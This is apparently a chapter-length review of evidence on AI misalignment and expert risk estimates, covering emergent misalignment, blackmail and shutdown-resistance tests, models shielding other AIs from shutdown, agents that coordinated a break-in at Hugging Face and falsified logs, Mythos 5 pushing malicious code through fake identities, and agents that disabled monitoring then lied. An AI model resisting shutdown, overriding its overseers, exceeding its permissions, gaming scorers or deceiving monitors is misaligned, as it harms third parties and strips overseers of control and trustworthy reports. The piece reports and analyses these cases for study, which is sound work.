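The laboratory result closest to hostility came from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues gave several models extra training on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. When the researchers then asked the models about unrelated subjects, some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, the retrained version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, reports that the effects were strongest in GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

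Betley and colleagues also trained some models on secure code, and others on the same kind of flawed code but with the user asking for it for teaching purposes. Neither group became malicious, so the effect depended on the flawed code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws. One explanation is that a model learns what sort of character would secretly give people unsafe code, then answers other questions as that character would.

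Later work at Anthropic supports this explanation. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues saw similar misbehaviour in a model that learned to cheat on its tasks during realistic training. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation but not when it acted as an agent. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the model read documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad.

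However, the character is not consistently evil. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares four models trained on insecure code with the same models instructed to act evil. The instructed models gave more evil answers on average, scoring about 50 compared with 28. The models trained on insecure code gave less evil answers as questions moved further from the training material, with an average correlation of −0.75. Under the instruction, the average correlation was only −0.08, although one of the four models showed much the same pattern in both cases.

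*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that after some kinds of harmful training, a model's description of itself matched its behaviour. After other kinds, the model gave harmful answers at a high rate but described itself as an aligned AI and did not recognise those answers as its own.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model on benevolent goals that matched those of the good Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, in which the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the original Terminator. This training had not included those goals, so the model must have drawn on what it had learned about the films in earlier training.

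An AI can therefore acquire a hostile character even if it gains nothing from hostility. But the researchers deliberately steered this model towards a famous killer, and most of the evidence in both studies is what models say. A model could say hateful things because it is playing a role. A stronger test would give a model the chance to hurt someone when doing so would set back its own goal. These experiments show one way active malice could arise, but they don't contradict Greenblatt's low estimate of how often it would cause extinction.

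### Whether stories about evil AI make models worse

Anthropic now blames the blackmail on fiction and other internet text that portrays AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation", according to a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company added that its later training at the time had made the problem neither better nor worse.

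Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude 4 treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. Nearly all of the safety training they gave it consisted of ordinary conversations, so it had little guidance on how to behave when it could act on its own.

Anthropic tested its explanation in two ways. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Anthropic also trained a model on documents about its principles for Claude and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The drop is consistent with Anthropic's explanation, but good stories might reduce blackmail whatever its cause.

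*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers trained small language models from scratch and varied what the models read about AI. They added documents that made up about 1% of the training text, including invented news articles, research papers and science fiction. They then asked the models thousands of two-choice questions in which one answer would help an AI gain resources, avoid shutdown or protect its goals. One question, inspired by *AI 2027*, asks a model whether it would make its successor loyal to the developers or to itself.

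| What the model read about AI | Harmful answers, on situations covered by the added documents | Harmful answers, on other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories and reports of AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Very little about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories and reports of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

These results only modestly support the idea that stories about evil AI make AI models evil. The extra documents about bad behaviour affected the model's answers only in the situations they described, so it may have learned only those answers. Removing nearly all discussion of AI helped more, but the filter removed neutral and favourable writing as well as alarming writing.

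The models then went through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Afterwards, the model that had read extra material about bad AIs gave fewer harmful answers than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train bad behaviour out of a model that has a clear idea of what bad behaviour is. The material about bad AIs did have a lasting harmful effect when they added it only near the end of the initial training.

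The benefit of good examples was larger and more durable. After this training, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs gave harmful answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But it was no less prone to emergent misalignment. All of these models were small, and choosing between two written answers is much simpler than deciding what to do with access to a company's email.

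Developers can add good examples without removing the warnings, which offers some reassurance to anyone who worries that books and essays about AI risk are teaching models to be dangerous. But *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, worries the problem could become far worse once models think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because writing about such AIs is much more negative.

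### Role-play and models that notice a test

If a model treats a test as a story, its behaviour might reflect how stories usually go more than what it would do in a real office. The Next Web argued that, in the blackmail case, the model had matched a familiar plot and produced the expected next scene. If so, the model could have produced that result without having goals.

Role-play could still be dangerous, because a threatening email does the same damage whether or not the sender means it. The important question is whether the model would stop role-playing if it believed the victim was real.

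The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they think they are being tested. In Anthropic's original study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. This suggests that models behave better when they notice a test, in which case laboratory results would understate the danger. But Anthropic did not assign these beliefs at random, and a model already inclined to behave well may also have been more likely to say it was in a test.

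Sutradhar and Roger told Qwen3.6-27B that the mailbox belonged to a real company, and the blackmail rate did not clearly change. The model may not have believed this, and the version they had trained further seldom mentioned a test in the first place.

Some models treat a test as a game. In DeepMind's version of the shutdown experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often produced reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle it was supposed to solve. Someone in an escape room might similarly suspect that an announcement ending the game early was part of the game. The test could therefore overstate how often a model would resist a genuine shutdown.

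Researchers usually judge whether a model has noticed a test by reading what it writes, but a model might suspect a test without saying so. A few results do not depend on pretence, such as a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a model reached real targets.

### How newer models behave

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored perfectly on the original tests and never resorted to blackmail. Part of the improvement came from training on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than later models without this training.

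When the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI declining to misbehave, harmful behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a person facing a moral dilemma worked just as well with far less text, even though those conversations looked nothing like the tests. This suggests that the training did more than teach the model to memorise responses, although Anthropic says it cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations it has not tested.

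Other retests have given conflicting results. Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that blackmail and similar behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve a goal, and almost disappeared without that language. But a study from two Californian universities found plenty of misbehaviour without any such language. Kahn (2026) reports both findings in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*.

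The Californian researchers asked seven leading models to assess or manage another AI when doing the job properly would get that AI shut down. All seven sometimes protected it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials in which it had previously worked well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, saying that the shutdown would be unethical.

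The models were also more protective of themselves when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with another model present and in 1% of trials alone. Dawn Song, who led the study, said her team did not know why. Possible explanations include role-play, imitation of the training data, an overly broad idea of harm, and a real wish to preserve other AIs.

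For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six developers for new kinds of failure. In one fictional case, an AI laboratory plans to remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states. In the story, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has objected on welfare grounds, and its managers have overruled it. Gemini interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In 12 of the 20 runs, it mentioned that it might be in a test, but it secretly sabotaged the work at about the same rate in the runs where it didn't. Only one other model acted secretly, in a single run, but most of the others sometimes intervened openly without permission.

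In another scenario, a company founder wants help hiding a payment to himself from his investors. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 13, but in another run it warned the investors after the founder told it to stop. The researchers designed these scenarios to find failures, so the rates do not measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

These cases widen the range of motives. Gemini seems to have acted out of concern for another AI, and GPT-5.5 out of concern for people it thought were being cheated. DeepSeek did what a dishonest person asked. None of them needed a hostile or self-protective motive to be dangerous, and in two cases the danger came from an AI that followed its own moral judgment against the people in charge.

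### Which motive fits the results

Hostility doesn't explain the results of the blackmail and shutdown experiments well. The models mostly did harm or resisted shutdown when something threatened them or their work, and behaved well otherwise. A purely hostile AI would try to do harm even without such a threat.

Complete indifference does not fit the models' behavior perfectly either. An indifferent AI would have no reason to discuss whether blackmail was wrong, or to prefer ethical ways of saving itself. Telling it to ignore ethics should also make no difference, but doing so roughly doubled the blackmail rate in Sutradhar and Roger's experiment. These models act more as if they give ethics some weight but sometimes let other considerations override it. Christiano's argument about slight concern is about AIs of that kind. However, the models in these tests harmed people for a gain that was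 large by their own standards, so the tests cannot show whether they would spare people if it meant giving up almost nothing.

Instrumental reasoning explains the shutdown results well and the blackmail results in part. Learned villainy best explains the contempt for humans that models showed after training on bad code, and it may explain why some models resorted to blackmail when they had no goal to protect. The two can also combine, since a model might pick up from stories the idea that a threatened AI fights back, and then reason carefully about how to do it. In either case, the people targeted would face a capable opponent.

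The results also bear on Zador and LeCun's claim that AI will serve whatever goals people set for it. Early models often failed to do so even without a survival instinct, as Soares and Yudkowsky had said an AI could. Yet Anthropic's later training reduced blackmail from 96% to zero in the same test. The models still had some reason to resist shutdown, but other priorities now outweighed it. No one yet knows whether such training would hold in a much more capable AI, in a situation that nobody had thought to test.

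## Incidents in which AI agents acted against people's interests

The executive in the blackmail test was fictional, but in July 2026 AI agents attacked real organisations and people during two separate tests of their hacking skills. An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. In both cases investigators could read the agents' written reasoning, which is better evidence about motive than most incidents provide.

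### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's developers had accidentally included some impossible tasks, where the weakness did not let anyone in.

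METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI let two METR staff members examine the records along with Ryan Greenblatt, who made the estimate of deaths from an AI takeover. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store, and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

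The agents organised themselves quite well. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that led back to this coordinator. Other agents recruited those that were nearly out of time, persuading them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. One recruiter argued that the other agent had already spoiled its chance of a valid score, so it had nothing to lose and could help hundreds of others.

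Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without completing it. However, they had read the paper that introduced the benchmark and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag. They attacked Hugging Face to look for records that would reveal how the scorer worked. METR thinks this was a stronger motive than stealing answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents expected, and the agents could have cheated successfully with the flags they already had.

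The agents that took part knew that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part. The report briefly describes an agent that called the activity malicious and refused. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it.

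Some agents also falsified the record of their actions, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. METR found this in about 7% of the records it examined. All the examples it saw were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not a human. But people rely on the same records to find out what an agent did, so a method that deceives a scorer could deceive an investigator too.

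METR's account has limits. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The agreed questions also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

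### "Skynet Day"

Some of the press understandably called the break-in at Hugging Face "Skynet Day". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that hundreds of machines had secretly worked together against the company, and that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

The name fits badly in other respects. Skynet attacks because people threaten it, but nobody had threatened these agents, and several of them crashed their own runs to benefit the group. Skynet also kills three billion people, whereas the harm to Hugging Face was minimal, according to the legal scholar Richard Sherwin (*Which AI myth will we embrace?*, 2026).

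While trying to pass a test, OpenAI's agents collected passwords, took administrative control of an OpenAI system, and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Nothing in their task required ill will towards Hugging Face, and METR reports none. Omohundro's chess robot, which would break into other machines and steal resources just to win more games, is a much better comparison than the Terminator.

Unlike the chess robot, many of the agents helped others to pass at the expense of their own chances. Nearly every agent that discovered the plot joined it, which casts some doubt on the hope, expressed by a commenter on Caplan's post, that AIs would police one another. But these agents were mostly copies of a few models facing the same problem, and AIs with conflicting goals might have less sympathy for one another.

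One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get. The small amount of damage is weak evidence against that view, because it was partly due to the agents pursuing a fairly harmless goal. OpenAI had chosen neither that goal nor the target.

### An attack on a software project

The second incident took place between 25 and 28 July at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. To measure the models' full abilities, the institute gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

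In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 could not solve the challenge in the intended way. It mistook an unrelated open-source software project for part of the simulated network and submitted malicious code to it. It then created several fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real harm. The institute admits that several attempts failed only narrowly, because a person was paying attention.

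UK AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. As at OpenAI, the agent misbehaved partly because the task looked impossible. In a number of runs, mistakes in the instructions had led it to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had instructed the agent either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them.

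Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the model rejected one method early on because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table". It later concluded that "the consequences are genuine" but carried on with the attack.

### Replaying the attack

It was unclear whether Mythos 5 knew that the maintainer was a real person. To find out whether this mattered, UK AISI replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection.

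An agent on a long task can't keep the whole record of its work in memory, so it periodically replaces the record with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real human with no connection to the test. The researchers then either let the model continue or asked it what it thought of the attack.

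After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it obeyed in 22 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate of disobedience could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the order clearly had a large effect, whereas information about the victim had none.

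Mythos 5 also made excuses. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file wasn't evidence either way. The researchers identified 15 kinds of bad argument, all of them supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 produced more of it than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain it.

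Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the company's own replays. In replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models (Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning about harm to real people, added before the attack began, cut the rate from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model gave it up in only 2% of replays, and clear evidence that the developers were real raised this only to 5%. Anthropic calls this effect "momentum". Because of its own progress notes, the model believed it had already settled whether its approach was acceptable.

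The two sets of experiments seem to conflict, since similar information made a large difference in one and none in the other. Timing probably explains the difference. UK AISI stepped in after Mythos 5 had committed to a plan and was about to submit the code. Anthropic's most effective warning came earlier, when the model was still choosing a plan.

Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It also said that the model had focused on its assigned task throughout and had pursued no goal of its own.

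### Whether other models do the same

Järviniemi and colleagues next gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges in which the intended route kept failing. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they looked in its reasoning for the main explanation.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
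|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

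The last two models have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged the attack to be wrong, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it did not think an attack would work. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 with the same attitude might well attack, and OpenAI's two later models did.

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing them. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it said that its tools' results were fabricated, so it may have thought that there was nobody to harm.

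### Whether the agents were indifferent

In UK AISI's replay, Mythos 5 behaved the same way whether its target was a person or a prop, as an indifferent agent would. This makes the replay the closest thing so far to an observation of indifference. When questioned, the model could say that the attack would hurt someone, so it understood the harm but ignored it while working. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows this combination.

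Anthropic's result, by contrast, is evidence against complete indifference, because an early warning about real people prevented most of the attacks. An indifferent agent would also have no need to persuade itself that its victim was imaginary. The model's excuses look more like the behaviour of someone who accepts a rule against hurting people and keeps finding reasons why it doesn't apply.

Another possible explanation for the effect of the warning is that Mythos 5 cared about the rules and not about the people. A hacking test usually forbids attacks on outsiders, so when Mythos 5 learned that the developers were real, it also learned that its testers would probably disapprove of attacking them. The effect of the order not to attack fits this explanation. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling a model that its target is a real person but that the testers have approved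 the attack. A model that cared about people would still hesitate.

The best explanation of the evidence is that a strong drive to finish the task overrode whatever concern the model had for people or rules. The model differs considerably from the superintelligence in Soares's argument, which has no such concern. Christiano relies on AI having a slight but steady concern, but Mythos 5's concern faded as it put more work into its plan. An AI that spends years on a project would have far more time to rationalize away its concern.

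None of this would have made much difference to the maintainer, but it affects what developers should do. If a model has some concern for people but loses it during long tasks, developers can try to train it to keep checking its plans, or use a second model to watch for excuses. Järviniemi and colleagues point out a weakness in the second approach. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed the misbehaviour because the model's reasoning made it sound legitimate.

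### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had twice treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

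Ordinary zeal could produce this behaviour, but so could a hidden goal, which would be more worrying. A zealous agent might remove a monitor because it is in the way of the job. Almost any agent with a hidden goal would also have a reason to remove it, because of instrumental convergence: escaping supervision is useful for almost any such goal. Investigators could check whether the monitoring was slowing the work down. If it was not, zeal would be a poor explanation. The false denial is also harder to explain by zeal, although an agent might lie just to avoid having its work undone.

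### How the cases came to light

Investigators found no agent in these incidents that aimed to harm humanity, or even one that wanted to harm its victims. This is useful evidence about how current agents usually go wrong, but the known cases are not a representative sample. Most come from hacking tests, often with safeguards switched off, so we should expect most of the misconduct to be hacking. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of an unusually permissive test, and UK AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

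The public also depends on developers and testers to find and disclose the cases. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists five companies that have done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and China's Moonshot AI. Even a company willing to disclose cases can miss some. Obsolete reported that Anthropic's first review found three cases in which its models had begun hacking real organisations. A later assessment by Anthropic, for which Claude reviewed 9.2 million records to look for more, covers four. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, UK AISI has searched about 40,000 records of its own past tests.

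This way of finding cases works best on careless agents. UK AISI noticed Mythos 5 because it sent data through a network that security staff watch for. An AI that hid its values until it could win, as Yudkowsky expects, would try to avoid leaving such a trace. The lack of hostility in the known cases is therefore weak evidence that a more capable AI would not be hiding it, but it is also not a sign of hidden hostility.

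### Machines that people build to kill

The agents in these incidents did not physically hurt anyone, but armies are also putting AI into weapons designed to kill. In the war in Ukraine, some drones carry software that can recognise a vehicle and steer towards it after jamming has cut the pilot's radio link. The software has no long-term goals and does not try to preserve itself, and any hostility is that of the people who launch the drones.

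One writer on the subject, Thorne, argues that misplaced trust in military AI is the nearer danger. Such trust can kill even when the machine is much simpler and has no desires. In a 2003 accident during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The crew were trying to protect their own side and had about a minute to decide. They accepted the system's identification and shot the plane down, killing both men on board.

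Thorne's claim is convincing about timing, because armies already rely on such systems and nobody has yet built a superintelligence. But the two dangers differ in scale. A drone that picks the wrong target might kill a few people, and even a nuclear war started by a false alarm would probably leave survivors, if RAND is right.

They are also more closely related than they look. Mythos 5 made a mistake much like the Patriot's when it took an outsider for part of the exercise. It then defended the mistake with a series of bad arguments for continuing. If a military AI had the same habit, a commander who asked it whether a target was genuine would hear a confident case for firing and might have only a minute to find the flaw.

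## What experts and the public believe, and what framing does

AI researchers know the technology better than almost anyone, although few are especially skilled at forecasting. In October 2023, the largest survey of them up to that time questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

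### How wording changed researchers' answers

Nearly all respondents answered a broad question about the long-run effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each also answered one of three narrower questions about extinction.

| Outcome in the question | Respondents | Median answer | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
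| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run effect of AI is extremely bad, for example human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

An AI that people cannot control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and if the wording made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap of four percentage points between the shares about one time in ten. But the result also fits a common finding in psychology that people often judge an outcome more likely when someone describes how it could happen.

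The first three questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can tell how many respondents had deaths in mind. Greenblatt estimated that about a quarter of AI takeovers would end in extinction. If he is right, a researcher who answered 10% and was thinking only of AI takeovers should put the chance of extinction at about 2.5%.

No question covered why an AI would harm people. The closest one was about eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043. The median respondent gave every trait at least an even chance except "take actions to attain power", the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. However, 54% of those asked about Stuart Russell's warning that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want" called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Many researchers therefore seem to take the problem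 of misaligned goals seriously without expecting AI to seek power by 2043.

They were also more hopeful than the headlines about extinction suggested. Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Of those asked, 55% attributed people's concerns about future risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

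The survey drew criticism, including a Scientific American article headlined *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some readers thought only a handful of researchers had answered the extinction questions. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that two types of question mentioned extinction, and that 97% of respondents answered some version of one and 95% answered some version of the other. The confusion probably arose because the survey divided respondents among several versions of the questions.

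### Newer surveys

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. About 10% of the nearly 20,000 researchers it invited responded, and it analysed 1,580 responses. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, the median answer to the first question in the table rose from 5% to 10%.

Few people need to have changed their minds for the median to double, because most respondents choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%. In 2023, about 47% of those who answered any of the three extinction questions gave at least 10%, and in 2024 the share was 51%. That small rise was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean answer to the first question rose only from about 16% to 18%.

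Even so, the respondents were more worried about other things. While 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 46% thought the same about powerful AI with the wrong goals. Portfolio also describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanent ruin on a similar scale) when asked an open question about their main concern. These results are compatible, because someone might put the chance of disaster at 10% and still spend more time worrying about harms that are already happening.

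AI Impacts thinks its newer survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals the survey draws on. People who choose to take part in discussions of AI risk give much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% range from an audience at Harvard University, who answered a question close to the first one in the table before the event. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Neither group is typical of AI researchers.

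Surveys about "catastrophe" can also sound more alarming than they are. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. But the definition of catastrophic included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause.

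In October 2026, the technology publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers more directly about AI that improves itself. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% thought it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most thought the main dangers came from how people would use AI and how its spread would affect society.

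### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He posted on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI developers sincerely thought their work "could kill us all" before the end of 2030. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his posts and several replies from other researchers.

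Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal estimate and that he considered the risk from current models low.

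Others soon gave their own figures. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

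Not everyone who supported Coxon was predicting extinction. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know how likely literal extinction was, but AI could go badly for humanity in many ways. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This is a warning about AI takeover, which Christiano has long thought might leave people alive.

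These statements show that some researchers at the leading companies are frightened, but not how many, because people who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to reply to him. Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers expressed more fear in private than in public, a claim outsiders can't check. A confidential survey of staff at the leading companies would be much better evidence than either the posts or the AI Impacts surveys.

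### How much the estimates are worth

Prominent people's estimates of the probability of doom range from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives 99.99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% for Elon Musk and 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. LeCun, who has since founded AMI Labs, called any figure a wild guess but thought doom "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Many of these estimates refer to different events, because some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

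The lowest estimates from a formal study come from superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked 88 of them, along with specialists in several fields, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
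| AI specialists | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Specialists in existential risk | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 4.75% (median) |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 10% (median) |
| Hubinger | 2026 | Extinction within ten years | Above 10% |

Hubinger's estimate is at least 26 times the superforecasters', although it covers a much shorter period. The superforecasters answered before AI began to advance much faster than most researchers had expected. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. The superforecasters might therefore give a higher figure today. But they have shown their skill on questions that are settled within months or years, and nobody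 has a record of predicting human extinction.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, put the chance of catastrophe at 10–20%, but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes both remarks.

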